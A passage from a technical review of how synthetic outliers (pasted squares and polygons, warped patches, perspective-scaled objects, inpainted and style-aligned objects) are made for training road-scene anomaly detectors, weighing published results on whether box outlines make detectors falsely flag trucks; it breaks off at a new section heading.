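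The results for refined squares support the same conclusion. Refinement leaves the pasted content square and only changes which pixels count as outliers, yet it raised AP by about as much as switching to polygons did (16.8 points on Lost & Found, 16.6 on Road Anomaly). If the two changes fixed separate problems, using both should add roughly 33 points on Lost & Found and 34 on Road Anomaly. The actual gains were 25 and 20. On Road Anomaly especially, either change alone gives most of the combined gain, so the two probably fix much the same problem.

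That shared problem could still be the outline. Refinement breaks up the labelled region, so being inside a square predicts the label less well, even though the square remains visible in the image. With refinement, polygons still add 8.4 points of AP on Lost & Found and 3.3 on Road Anomaly. This gain is the better estimate of what outline might contribute on its own, although the content still differs and the table does not report the spread across repeated training runs. Cutting each patch with a polygon taken from a different patch, at equal area, would vary the outline without favouring detailed content.

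The polygons may also be less varied than the name suggests. If 100 corners are scattered uniformly at random over a square, the smallest convex polygon around them has, on average, about a dozen sides and covers 88% of the square. This shape is close to a box with its corners trimmed, and still looks much like the back of a lorry. Patches with few corners, or with corners bunched together, give more irregular shapes.

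Another reason for caution in applying this result to the Zagreb detector is that SLEEG's outliers come from the same street scenes as its inliers, so SLEEG can't detect them by foreign texture. It has to use the outline, the paste border or the clash with the surroundings. Zhang and Mazurowski's networks learned shape under similar conditions, when no other cue was available. SLEEG's outlier head also has three convolutional blocks on top of a fixed network, and a read-out module of similar depth could extract shape in *Shape or Texture*. SLEEG is therefore more likely to learn a shape shortcut than a detector trained on sofas and sheep, and changing the outline should affect it more.

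Foreign content seems to matter more than polygons. Tu and colleagues replaced the external outliers in DenseHybrid with their own patches. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP was 63.8 with the original outliers, 56.2 with polygons and 60.5 with refined polygons. FPR95 rose from 6.1% with the original outliers to 22.2% with polygons and 18.6% with refined polygons. The figures for the original outliers come from the original DenseHybrid paper and the others from a reimplementation, which may explain some of the difference.

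The polygons also show no clear benefit for trucks. On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, where flagging a truck counts as an error, SLEEG had an FPR95 of 36.4%, compared with 9.8% for DenseHybrid. SLEEG's training may even make trucks more likely to be flagged, because a randomly chosen piece of a Cityscapes scene sometimes contains part of a truck, which is labeled as an outlier unless refinement removes it.

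### Generated patches

A generative model can supply the outliers instead. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* presents NFlowJS, which trains on patches from a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into images through a series of reversible steps. This method needs no outside image collection, so it avoids the mislabelled taxis and trailer trucks in ImageNet. However, a flow produces a rectangular grid of pixels, so each patch keeps a rectangular outline unless a further step trims it.

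The ablations cover the loss function and outlier score, the choice of generative model, pre-training and temperature scaling, which adjusts how confident the class probabilities are. None of them tests outline or rotation. The benchmark results vary widely with the choice of test. NFlowJS had an FPR95 of 0.4% on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, which scores only the road, and 34.7% on the anomaly track. Flagged vehicles may not explain the gap, because the two tracks also use different images and different unknown objects, but a low rate on the road does not imply a low rate in the rest of the scene.

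### Thin rectangles in factory inspection

Rectangles don't have to look like trucks. Schlüter, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*, developed a method for finding manufacturing defects that varies the proportions of its patches. It takes a rectangle from one normal image, resizes it and blends it into another. For an image of width W, the patch width is

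w = W × (0.06 + r), with r drawn from a Gamma(2, 0.1) distribution

subject to upper and lower limits that depend on the product. The method draws the height separately by the same rule. A Gamma distribution of this kind produces mostly small values and now and then a large one. Leaving the limits aside, about 36% of the patches in a square image have one side at least twice as long as the other, and about 14% have one at least three times as long. The later resizing keeps these proportions.

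The blending also removes the seam. Simple pasting copies brightness and colour, so the values jump at the edge of the patch. Poisson blending copies the differences between neighbouring pixels, then solves for the image that best reproduces them while matching the surroundings exactly along the edge. A dark patch on a light background becomes lighter but keeps its internal detail. Each pixel's label depends on how much the blending changed that pixel. The label is zero or low where the new content looks just like the old, so the labelled region is often not a rectangle.

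On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, a model trained this way had an AUROC of 97.2 for telling defective images from normal ones. In the same set-up, training on outliers made by simple pasting in the style of *CutPaste* gave 84.5, and blending patches without moving or resizing them gave 88.9.

Schlüter and colleagues used the same distribution of patch sizes for the competing methods, so proportions can't explain these differences, and the results don't show whether thin rectangles help. The gain over simple pasting comes from some combination of the blending, the resizing and the labels. With plain yes-or-no labels the AUROC was 95.9, so the blending and resizing probably account for most of the gain. If this carries over to road scenes, softening the paste border may help more than changing the outline. The two settings are only loosely comparable, because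 the defects are subtle faults in familiar objects, unlike a mattress on the road.

Models trained on outliers with varied proportions and no hard seam still flagged some normal images. Schlüter and colleagues warn that the method may mark rare but normal variations as defects. In chest X-rays, for instance, it responded more strongly to medical tubes than to the disease. An unusual truck is also a rare but normal variation, and changing the outline of the training outliers would not obviously keep a detector from flagging it.

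### Rescaling and rotating objects in lidar scans

Changing the geometry of training outliers can also create new shortcuts. This is easiest to see in lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and represents a scene as a cloud of points. A simple way to make a training outlier would be to enlarge or shrink a known object, such as a car, until it is no longer recognizable, but the altered object carries traces of the resizing that a detector could learn to rely on.

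One trace is the density of the points. A scanner sends its pulses at fixed angular steps, so the number that hit a flat surface facing it is roughly

N = (width × height) / (distance² × horizontal step × vertical step)

with the steps in radians. At 20 metres, with steps of 0.2° and 0.4°, a surface 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high receives about 300 points. A real surface twice as wide and twice as high would receive about 1,200. If a program simply doubles the coordinates of the original points, the enlarged object still has only 300, a quarter of the right density. A shrunken object is too dense by the same reasoning. A detector could learn to flag any object whose density doesn't suit its distance, a rule that fits all the training outliers and no real one.

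The position of an object's base can also reveal that it has been resized. If a car 1.5 metres high is shrunk by half around its centre, its underside ends up 37.5 centimetres above the road. If it is doubled in size, its underside ends up 75 centimetres below the road. Moving the object back to road level fixes this, but correcting the density means adding or deleting points to imitate a real scan.

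Rotating an object around a vertical axis avoids both problems, since the object keeps its size, its number of points and its contact with the road. But rotating a whole car doesn't make it an outlier, because its shape stays the same. Rotation produces an unfamiliar shape only if one part of the object turns relative to the rest, like a layer of a Rubik's cube.

Rotating a scanned object introduces its own artifact, because a scanner records only the surfaces that face it. After a half turn, those surfaces are on the far side and the empty side faces the sensor, which doesn't happen when a real object is scanned. Small angles reduce the problem, and so would simulating a scan of a complete three-dimensional model.

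### Giving inliers the same transformations

Like the box cue earlier, such traces matter only to the extent that they are more common among outlier pixels than among inlier pixels. If known objects in the training scenes are also rotated and keep their inlier labels, a detector gains little from learning what rotation looks like. The same goes for resizing, blending and pasting.

If every outlier pixel has the trace but only 1% of inlier pixels do, the trace adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the log-odds, enough to outweigh considerable contrary evidence. If 80% of outlier pixels and 20% of inlier pixels have it, it adds 1.4, and if the shares are equal, it adds nothing. Transforming a few inliers would not balance the shares, because inlier pixels vastly outnumber outlier pixels in a road scene and most of them would remain untouched.

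When most outliers carry the trace, matching the shares exactly would mean altering most of the scene, and the simplest way to do that is to transform the whole image. Schlüter and colleagues rotate some of their training images by up to 5° before they cut and blend any patches, so the patch and its surroundings both come from rotated images. The Zagreb group mirrors its scenes after pasting, which has the same effect. Random patch size, however, applies only to the outliers. Road scenes already contain inliers of every size, so size alone does little to distinguish the outliers, but small upright boxes are much rarer among inliers than among the pasted outliers.

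For outlines, the shared rule leads to the control suggested earlier, which is to paste known content in the same shapes and label it as inlier. This conflicts with SLEEG. If a polygon of Cityscapes wall lands in the middle of the road, Tu and colleagues label it an outlier because it is out of place, whereas the shared rule labels it an inlier because wall is a known class. A detector can't learn from both labels, and the right choice depends on whether it should flag known things that are out of place. The inlier label looks better for avoiding false alarms on trucks, since it breaks the link between a pasted box and the unknown class, but it may also make the detector less likely to flag a fallen wall.

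The rule also fails where the transformation itself makes an object abnormal. Schlüter and colleagues rotate only four of the ten kinds of object in their inspection data, those with no fixed orientation. For a part that must sit in a certain position, such as a transistor on a circuit board, rotation or misplacement can be the defect the model should find. Similarly, in road scenes, a truck is still ordinary when mirrored or tilted by a few degrees, but turning trucks by 90° and labelling them as inliers would teach the detector to accept overturned trucks. Bevandić and colleagues list crashed vehicles among the things missing from the 20,000 images of Vistas, so the ordinary training scenes would do little to correct this.

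## Experiments with perspective-consistent outliers

Researchers can make a pasted outlier follow the camera's perspective by warping it as if seen at an angle, scaling it to suit its distance, or placing it on the ground. Only warping changes a rectangle's shape. Scaling and placement might still reduce false alarms on trucks by keeping the training outliers away from the sizes and positions that trucks usually have.

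### Warping a rectangle

The mathematical tool for the warp is a homography, the transformation that relates two views of the same flat surface. It moves a point (x, y) to

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + k) / (gx + hy + 1)

If g and h are zero, the formulas can only shift, stretch, rotate or slant a rectangle, and its opposite sides stay parallel. Otherwise, the shared denominator allows the sides to converge, as the edges of a road do in a photo. Choosing where one corner should go gives two equations, so four corners give enough to fix the eight constants. A homography can therefore turn a rectangle into any convex four-sided outline. *HomographyAD* (2025), a method for factory inspection, calculates its homographies this way from eight corner offsets. However, it warps images of normal products to teach a network about their shape, not to make training outliers.

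One of the outlines a homography can produce is the side of a truck. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels looks along a road, and a truck stands parallel to the road, 3 metres to the right. Its side is 3 metres high and 10 metres long, with the near end 10 metres ahead and the far end 20 metres ahead. If the camera is half a metre above the bottom of the truck's body, a point a fraction s along the truck and a fraction t up its side appears at

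x′ = 600 / (1 + s)

y′ = (600t − 100) / (1 + s)

in pixels to the right of the image centre and above it. The near edge is 600 pixels high and the far edge 300, and the two are 300 pixels apart. The truck's midpoint is 200 pixels from the near edge and only 100 from the far edge. The same formulas applied to a rectangular picture of a sofa would give it exactly the truck's outline.

Warping the training outliers would therefore weaken the upright rectangle as a cue, but it could also make the outliers look more like the sides of vehicles. This risk is greater with a realistic warp than with a random one. A truck's vertical edges stay vertical in the image if the camera is level, whereas moving an outlier's four corners at random usually tilts its vertical edges.

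The earlier log-odds calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 2% of inlier pixels lie inside an upright rectangle and another 2% inside the slanted outline of a vehicle's side. These figures and the shares of outlier pixels below are invented.

| Training outliers | Inside an upright rectangle | Inside a vehicle-side outline | Added to a truck seen square-on | Added to a truck seen at an angle |
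|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright rectangles | 98% | 0.5% | +3.89 | −1.39 |
| Realistic warps | 30% | 68% | +2.71 | +3.53 |
| Random warps | 5% | 10% | +0.92 | +1.61 |

In this example, realistic warps make trucks seen square-on look slightly less like outliers, but make trucks seen at an angle look much more like them. Random warps reduce the largest contribution, but still make the angled view look more like an outlier than upright rectangles did.

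No published experiment on road scenes seems to have tested this argument. A suitable test would be to train three detectors, one each on upright, realistically warped and randomly warped patches with the same content and area, then count the truck pixels each detector flags by viewing angle. All three sets of patches should go through the same resampling, because warping leaves traces in the pixels. *Learning to Segment via Cut-and-Paste* gives a reason for caution. Its results got much worse when the pasting mask had a lower resolution than the images, which the paper attributes to subtle artifacts that let the network cheat.

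The closest evidence on outlines comes from factory inspection. Schlüter and colleagues tried patches shaped like five overlapping random ellipses instead of rectangles, and concluded that shape is unimportant once sizes and proportions vary enough. Replacing their patch selection with that of *CutPaste* made the results much worse, but this also removed the resizing and limited each image to one patch. The ellipse result is evidence against a large benefit from warping, at least for finding defects. It is weaker evidence about trucks, since an inspection benchmark need not contain normal objects with the same outline as the patches.

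### Size, distance and position

Scaling has a simpler formula:

image size = focal length × object size / distance

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object half a metre wide spans 50 pixels at 20 metres and 10 pixels at 100 metres. Distance also determines how far below the horizon the object's base appears. If the camera is level and 1.5 metres above flat ground, its base is 2,000 × 1.5 / 20 = 150 pixels below the horizon at 20 metres and 30 pixels below it at 100 metres. Once the real size and position of a pasted object are chosen, its size in the image is fixed.

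The fixed-size patches from Zagreb do not follow this rule. In a full-size Cityscapes image of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, a square covering 5% of the area is about 324 pixels wide. An object of that width in the image would be 16 metres across if it were on the road 100 metres ahead. At 15 metres, it would be about 2.4 metres across, close to the width of a truck. Randomizing the patch size removes the link with truck size, but the size still does not depend on distance.

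Pasting at random positions also gives a detector no reason to learn where objects belong. *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018) used randomly pasted ImageNet boxes for training. One of its test sets consists of Vistas images in which an object from the scene is pasted again at a random position, without adjustment. In the examples shown, none of the models detect the copies. For those models, wrong size, wrong position and a paste border were evidently not enough to get a familiar object flagged. The result is weaker evidence about the box outline, because the copies probably had the outlines of the objects rather than of boxes.

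In *Traffic Context Aware Data Augmentation for Rare Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Li, Song and colleagues separated the effect of placement from that of scaling. They pasted cut-out traffic cones into road scenes and trained a model to draw boxes around cones and five kinds of road user, including cars and trucks. The AP figures here measure how well the model found those objects in real images.

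| Pasted cones | Cone AP | Cone precision | Cone recall | Road users, mean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 58.1 |
| Random position | 14.7 | 89.0 | 21.8 | 55.7 |
| On free road surface | 13.8 | 91.3 | 21.4 | 55.1 |
| On free road surface, scaled by distance | 17.9 | 90.6 | 27.1 | 55.7 |

Placement alone did not raise AP, while scaling added 4.1 points, mostly by helping the model find more cones. Without the placement rule, the model mistook taillights, traffic lights and marks in the sky for cones. Li and colleagues argue that keeping cones on the ground reduces such errors, and precision did rise by 2.3 points. Taillights are parts of vehicles, so this hints that placement affects false alarms on vehicles. But cones are a known class with a consistent appearance, and the table doesn't give the spread between training runs. Learning to find cones also lowered the model's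 performance on ordinary road users by two to three points, and correct perspective did not reverse the drop.

Other work on known objects follows the same geometry. *Learning to Segment via Cut-and-Paste* moves objects sideways along the same image row, which keeps their size correct on flat ground. Its predicted masks were 72% accurate, compared with 68% when objects were pasted anywhere. *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) picks a random distance of up to 60 metres and calculates an object's size and position from it. It also deliberately breaks this relationship to study how networks judge distance.

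### A scale map for the road

Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022), in *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, brought distance into both the training outliers and the network. Their starting point is a scale map, which gives the width in pixels that a one-metre object would have at each point on the road. If H is the camera's height, θ its pitch relative to the road, f its focal length and v a pixel's vertical position relative to the image centre, counted upwards, then

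scale = (cos θ / H) × (f tan θ − v)

The second bracket is the number of pixel rows between the horizon and the point, so the scale is zero at the horizon and increases steadily towards the bottom of the image. For a level camera 1.5 metres above the road, a point 150 rows below the horizon has a scale of 100 pixels per metre, which gives the 50 pixels calculated above for a half-metre object at 20 metres.

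The method uses the map as follows:

1. Lay an imaginary grid on the road, with lines every 3.5 metres along it and every metre across it.
2. Shift each crossing by a random amount, typically around half a metre, and choose a random subset of the crossings as positions for obstacles.
3. Multiply the permitted physical size, 0.25 to 0.55 metres, by the scale at each position. At 20 metres this allows objects of 25 to 55 pixels, and at 100 metres, 5 to 11 pixels.
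4. Pick a Cityscapes object that already has a suitable size in pixels, cut it out along its outline and paste it in.
5. Train the network to separate obstacle pixels from road, and supply the scale map twice in each block of the decoder, the part that turns image features into a full-size outlier map.

An object's size in the fourth step is the average of its width, its height and the square root of its area. Picking an object of the right size avoids the artifacts of resizing one. The objects include vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and lights, which are all known classes. A car photographed from 75 metres away is about 40 pixels high. Pasted 20 metres ahead, it looks like a toy car 40 centimetres high, and the network learns to classify it as an obstacle.

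### Injection and network input compared

Lis and colleagues tested the injected objects and the network input separately. Their comparison method, uniform injection, picks objects of any size and spreads them evenly over the image rather than placing them on a grid on the road. Besides AP, they report a component-level F1 score, which rewards finding individual obstacles and penalises false detections, so a large obstacle doesn't outweigh several small ones. The figures are averages over three training runs. They tested on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and a version of the Lost and Found test set without known classes such as pedestrians and bicycles.

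| Injection | Scale map in network | Obstacle track F1 | Obstacle track AP | Lost and Found F1 | Lost and Found AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-aware | Yes | 67.1 ± 1.7 | 75.2 ± 0.1 | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 87.4 ± 0.4 |
| Perspective-aware | No | 52.5 ± 6.7 | 70.6 ± 1.0 | 63.5 ± 3.9 | 86.0 ± 0.8 |
| Uniform | Yes | 56.1 ± 1.7 | 77.1 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 2.6 | 82.1 ± 3.3 |
| Uniform | No | 43.7 ± 6.6 | 73.3 ± 1.7 | 48.5 ± 6.4 | 74.5 ± 10.2 |

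Without the map in the network, perspective-aware injection raised F1 by 8.8 points on the obstacle track and 15.0 on Lost and Found. With the map, the gains were 11.0 and 16.2 points. The map itself added 12.4 to 14.6 points on the obstacle track, but only 3.9 to 5.1 on Lost and Found. Each change therefore helps without the other, although the 8.8-point gain is not much larger than the variation between runs.

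Perspective-aware injection did less well on AP, lowering it on the obstacle track by about two points with the map and almost three without. Lis and colleagues observed that networks trained with uniform injection often cover more of each large object but miss small ones and raise small false alarms. Because AP is computed over pixels, covering more of a large object raises it, while missed small objects and small false alarms barely change it. AP and F1 also conflict in their comparison with DenseHybrid, which had a higher AP on the obstacle track (87.1 against 75.2) but a much lower F1 (50.7 against 67.1).

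The false alarms that disappeared were mostly close to the car. Leaves, wet patches and tile edges a few metres ahead can cover as many pixels as a real obstacle far away, but anything that covers so few pixels at close range is too small to be dangerous. This convincingly explains why the method works, but it has little to do with box shapes, because the objects have their own outlines under both kinds of injection.

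The comparison also can't separate the effect of scaling from that of placement, because uniform injection changes both. Part of the gain must come from matching the size of the test obstacles. On validation data for the two benchmarks, objects of 0.25 to 0.55 metres gave F1 scores of 65.1 and 62.5, while objects of 0.75 to 1.25 metres gave 49.5 and 50.3, even though both sets followed the perspective of the road. Lis and colleagues list results for "all sizes" beside these and take them as evidence for a narrow range, but those figures are identical to the uniform-injection results on the test sets, so they can't be fairly compared with validation scores.

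Other ways of supplying perspective worked less well. Giving the network each pixel's coordinates instead of the map produced F1 scores of 54.8 and 63.8, hardly better than giving it neither. Warping the whole image into a view from above, a homography of the road plane, reduced the scores to 45.2 and 20.3. Lis and colleagues say such warping causes visual artifacts. These lower scores come from warping the detector's input, and warping only the training outliers might do less harm.

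The map seems to tolerate rough calibration. The obstacle track has no camera data, so Lis and colleagues assumed the Cityscapes focal length and a camera height of 1.5 metres, then estimated the horizon from the top of the visible road. In the level-camera example, placing the horizon 16 rows too high would change the scale by about a tenth at 20 metres but by more than half at 100 metres. The map still improved F1 by at least 12 points on this track.

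### From the road surface to vehicle bodies

These gains may not carry over to trucks, because both test sets score only the road surface. The map is also valid only for points on the road. For a point partway up a truck, it gives the scale of the road that would appear at that height in the image. In the level-camera example, a point one metre above the ground on a truck 20 metres away is 50 rows below the horizon. Road at that height in the image would be 60 metres away, so the map gives a scale of 33 pixels per metre instead of 100. Everything higher than the camera appears above the horizon, where the formula gives negative values. With the camera at 1.5 metres, this affects the upper 2.5 metres of a 4-metre truck at any distance.

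Perspective-aware injection could still help with trucks in a detector that scores the whole scene. At 15 metres, its outliers would be 33 to 73 pixels across, while the back of a truck is more than 300 pixels wide. A detector could learn that something so large at that position is not an outlier, even if it has a box outline. But a sofa on the road, about 270 pixels wide at the same distance, would also look too large to be an outlier. If pieces of vehicles are used as obstacles, a detector that judges size badly may also flag distant cars and trucks.

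### Later methods

Newer detectors achieve a higher AP than that of Lis and colleagues without a scale map. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) list obstacle-track APs of 91.8 for RbA and 93.3 for Mask2Anomaly, compared with 75.2 for the perspective-aware detector. These results show that a detector can find most obstacle pixels without perspective information, but not that such information is useless, because the two newer detectors also use different networks and training outliers from COCO.

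Much of the later work tries to reduce false alarms in other ways. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2025) scores whole segments instead of single pixels, much as Mask2Anomaly does. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Karthik and Georgescu) uses the similarity between consecutive video frames. *FlowCLAS* (2024) still pastes objects at a random scale and location.

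Methods that generate outliers for training data have begun to account for perspective again. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) restricts new objects to suitable regions such as the road. *ClimaOoD* also adjusts their size. It samples 64 boxes in the drivable area of each scene and sets each box's height to the image height divided by the box's vertical position. This rule is looser than the scale map, because on flat ground an object's height in the image should be proportional to its distance below the horizon.

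*ClimaOoD* measured how removing this rule affected the generated images, but not how it affected detectors. Without the rule, FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, rose from 175.2 to 190.2 (lower is better). The correlation between a segmentation model's uncertainty on the generated outliers and on real ones fell from 0.86 to 0.77. The rule evidently made the outliers more realistic, but a detector trained without it might have performed just as well. The paper's detector tests compare complete training sets, which also differ in weather, scenery and objects.

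Mu and colleagues come closer to testing placement. They take objects that normally stand beside the road in Cityscapes and paste them onto the road, so that only their position is wrong. People then remove images with floating objects or distorted perspective, which leaves more than 6,000. Adding these images to the training data raised AP on Road Anomaly from 92.1 to 94.1. Mu and colleagues attribute the gain to learning scene layout, but the detector also had more training data. They don't report results without the manual filtering, so the contribution of correct perspective is unknown.

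The finished detector had an FPR95 of 2.5% on the anomaly track, which also scores vehicles. In the published examples, it still wrongly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains. Mu and colleagues attribute these errors to textures and layouts that were absent from the training scenes. If they are right, the detector flagged the carriage because it was an unfamiliar vehicle, and not necessarily because of its outline.

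## Remedies that change the content or appearance of outliers

Pasted outliers differ from the road scene in colour, sharpness and lighting as well as in outline. If detectors rely mainly on the differences in appearance rather than outline, making the outliers look more natural could reduce false alarms more than varying their shape. No study seems to have compared the two approaches in the same detector. Separate experiments have examined appearance, and two of them report results for individual vehicle classes.

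### Matching the style of the street scene

In *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023) suspected that detectors learn to recognise the look of COCO photographs. Like Tian and colleagues, they pasted objects cut from COCO at random positions in Cityscapes scenes, but they first passed each object through an image generator trained on Cityscapes. The generator separates an image's content from its style, so it can rebuild a sheep with the colours and surface quality of a street scene.

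They then fine-tuned only the final layer of a segmentation network, with and without this step. The table gives results on Fishyscapes Lost & Found for three of the five outlier scores they tried.

| Outlier score | AP, plain objects | AP, style-aligned | FPR95, plain objects | FPR95, style-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the highest class probability | 32.3 | 51.2 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Free energy | 52.3 | 69.9 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
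| Gap between highest and lowest raw class score | 45.0 | 66.3 | 9.1 | 5.7 |

In the style experiment, AP rose by 16 to 21 points across all five scores. Tu and colleagues gained about as much by replacing squares with polygons, but their detector and starting point were different, so the two gains can't be ranked. The style experiment shows that appearance matters a lot when the outliers already have natural outlines.

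Style alignment makes foreign texture less useful as a cue but leaves the pasted object's outline and position unchanged. A detector might even rely more on the outline as a result, as it might if researchers stylised whole scenes. The generator could also leave traces on the outliers, which are the only objects that pass through it.

The gain may also depend on the test images, because Lost & Found has the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. On the web photographs of Road Anomaly, the best version of the method reached an AP of 46.4 and an FPR95 of 38.1%, compared with 45.1 and 44.6% for PEBAL. Zhang and colleagues don't report results on Road Anomaly without style alignment. They show false alarms on unfamiliar fences and suspect domain shift, but they don't count errors on vehicles.

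### Painting new objects into the scene

Inpainting avoids pasting a foreign photograph altogether. An image model fills a chosen region of the street scene with new content that matches a text prompt and, ideally, the surrounding light and perspective. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, used this to train models that draw a box around each object instead of scoring pixels. Their procedure has four steps:

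1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene. Its 90 suggestions include penguins, sofas, crates and bookshelves.
2. Choose a region to edit, either the bounding box of a known object or a fixed-size box at a random place on free road.
3. Cut out a larger square around the region, 128, 256 or 512 pixels wide depending on the object's size. Enlarge it to 512 pixels if necessary, let the image model (Stable Diffusion) paint the object, and put the square back.
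4. Check the result with Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt, and correct the box or label.

The larger crop gives the image model some of the scene to match. It also helps with small objects, which the ordinary procedure often fails to produce, according to *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025). Enlarging a 128-pixel crop to 512 pixels gives the model four times as many pixels in each direction.

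Generated edits still fail often enough to need checking. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes manually discarding edits that produced no object, barely changed the background or removed an existing object. In the Ilyas study, the image model sometimes replaced a car with another car.

Pasting the whole crop back could create a new cue, a faint square around each outlier, because resizing and repainting may alter pixels outside the new object. Known objects rarely carry these traces, because Ilyas and colleagues restored the original photograph wherever the model painted another car. If they had kept the repainted cars and labelled them as cars, the traces would have been a less reliable sign of an outlier.

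### Do vehicle boxes leave a cue behind?

An outlier painted over a truck takes the truck's position and, at first, its box. When Ilyas and colleagues trained on these original boxes, AP (here a measure of how well predicted boxes match real objects) was 1.3 on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, compared with 46.9 when they trained on boxes that Grounding DINO had fitted to the new objects. A penguin may fill only a small part of a truck's box, so a model trained on the original boxes probably learns to predict boxes that are far too large.

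Fitting the boxes doesn't remove the position cue. The training images originally contained 8,029 labelled trucks, and 2,643 of them lost their labels in the editing. If an outlier replaced each of those 2,643, the odds of finding an outlier at a truck's position were about 1 to 2, compared with 1 to 5 for labelled objects overall. Being where a truck would normally be would then add about 0.95 to the log-odds that an object is an outlier. The true figure is lower, because some edits left no object and a model can't identify exactly which positions belonged to trucks.

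On the other hand, when outliers replace vehicles, position alone can't completely separate the two, as it might if every outlier lay on empty road. The road boxes are the same size at every distance, so an object painted in one may be too large far away or too small nearby. *ClimaOoD* makes a similar criticism of earlier work that generated outliers in randomly chosen boxes.

The study reports how well the model still found each known class in ordinary street images. The second column below gives the share of labelled objects that the editing removed from the training data.

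| Class | Labels removed | AP, no outliers in training | AP, inpainted outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 18% | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Truck | 33% | 42.8 | 40.6 |
| Trailer | 33% | 16.6 | 13.4 |
| Bus | 0% | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| Motorcycle | 23% | 47.3 | 44.9 |
| Bicycle | 37% | 35.8 | 32.3 |
| Pedestrian | 0% | 42.3 | 41.4 |

The decline doesn't seem to come from a penalty on box-like shapes, because buses are at least as box-shaped as trucks but lost only 0.7 points, while bicycles lost 3.5. Ilyas and colleagues attribute nearly all of the decline to classes that were both rare and replaced. Trailers lost the largest share of their AP, about a fifth, but they had only 429 labelled examples left. These results don't measure how often the model called a truck an outlier, because AP also falls when the model misses a truck or confuses it with a bus.

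Cars provide more direct evidence about label noise. The image model regenerated a car in 1,307 of the 9,952 places where it should have generated something else. AP for cars was 51.0 when Ilyas and colleagues left these labelled as outliers and 54.7 when they restored the originals. Correctly labelled cars outnumbered the mislabelled ones by about 29 to 1. This weakens the Zagreb group's argument that a large majority of true inliers makes the taxis and lorries in ImageNet harmless, although the models and training methods differ.

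The false detections have no such breakdown. On Road Anomaly, the model trained with outliers made 419 correct detections and 1,222 false ones. A model trained only on known classes made 6,772 false detections, but the evaluation relabelled all its detections as outliers, so even a correctly recognised car could count as an error. The lower count for the first model therefore doesn't show that inpainting keeps vehicles from being flagged.

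Average AP for known classes fell less when fewer outliers were used. It was 40.0 with a quarter of the edited images, compared with 38.7 with all of them and 40.4 with none. AP on the obstacle track was 46.4 with a quarter, 48.7 with all and 12.0 with none.

### Inpainted and pasted outliers compared

Ilyas and colleagues didn't train a model on pasted outliers for comparison. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) compared training Mask2Anomaly with pasted COCO objects, two inpainted sets from *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, and their own method, which generates the entire image.

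To do this, they paste the mask of an unknown object into the label map of a Cityscapes scene, not into the photograph. An image generator then turns the altered map into a picture, using a prompt that names the object, a city, the weather and the time of day. The same generator produces the road, the trucks and the outlier, so its traces no longer distinguish the outlier, and pasting leaves no seam.

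| Training outliers | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted COCO objects | 79.7 | 13.5 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 90.5 | 2.0 |
| Inpainted, first set | 82.3 | 36.7 | 68.8 | 11.4 | 87.4 | 3.1 |
| Inpainted, second set | 78.0 | 24.6 | 73.0 | 9.2 | 87.0 | 2.1 |
| Entire image generated | 85.5 | 22.4 | 76.6 | 10.2 | 85.7 | 7.2 |

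Pasted objects gave the best results on Fishyscapes Static, where the test outliers are also pasted. A detector that had learned to recognise pasting would produce this pattern, which also appears in the Zagreb results. On the real images, generating the entire scene gave an AP 6 to 7 points higher than pasting objects.

More natural outliers, however, didn't reliably reduce false alarms, as measured by FPR95. All three alternatives to pasting had a worse FPR95 on Road Anomaly, and on Lost & Found only one was better, by a fraction of a point. The inpainting study's own FPR95 for pasted objects on Road Anomaly was 18.5%, so the real gap may be smaller than in the table. In the same study, inpainting improved both measures for a second detector. Its AP rose from 59.2 to 69.4 with one inpainted set and 64.2 with the other, and its FPR95 fell from 27.1% to about 21.5%.

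Training matters as much as the images. Gao and colleagues reduced FPR95 on Road Anomaly from 22.4% to 7.5% by using a new loss and a step that ignores badly generated pixels. The loss compares outliers with both real and generated inliers, and it penalises the detector for scoring an inlier differently in its real and generated versions. Gao and colleagues had noticed that existing detectors often treat a change in a known object, such as an unusual car colour, as a sign of an outlier. The loss addresses this problem and could help with unusual trucks whatever their outline.

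One of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of inpainting traces. With the new training method, generating a scene and then inpainting an outlier gave an AP of 89.1 and an FPR95 of 8.2%, while generating both together gave 90.2 and 7.5%. The small difference suggests that most of the benefit came from varied weather and places rather than from blending the outlier more smoothly.

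Gao and colleagues also report segmentation accuracy by class on street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their network scored higher than an ordinary segmentation network on cars (80.0 against 77.9) but lower on trucks (49.4 against 50.8) and buses (49.3 against 50.7), while its average over all classes was seven points higher. These scores measure how well the network labels vehicles, not how often it flags them as outliers.

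### Familiar objects in the wrong place

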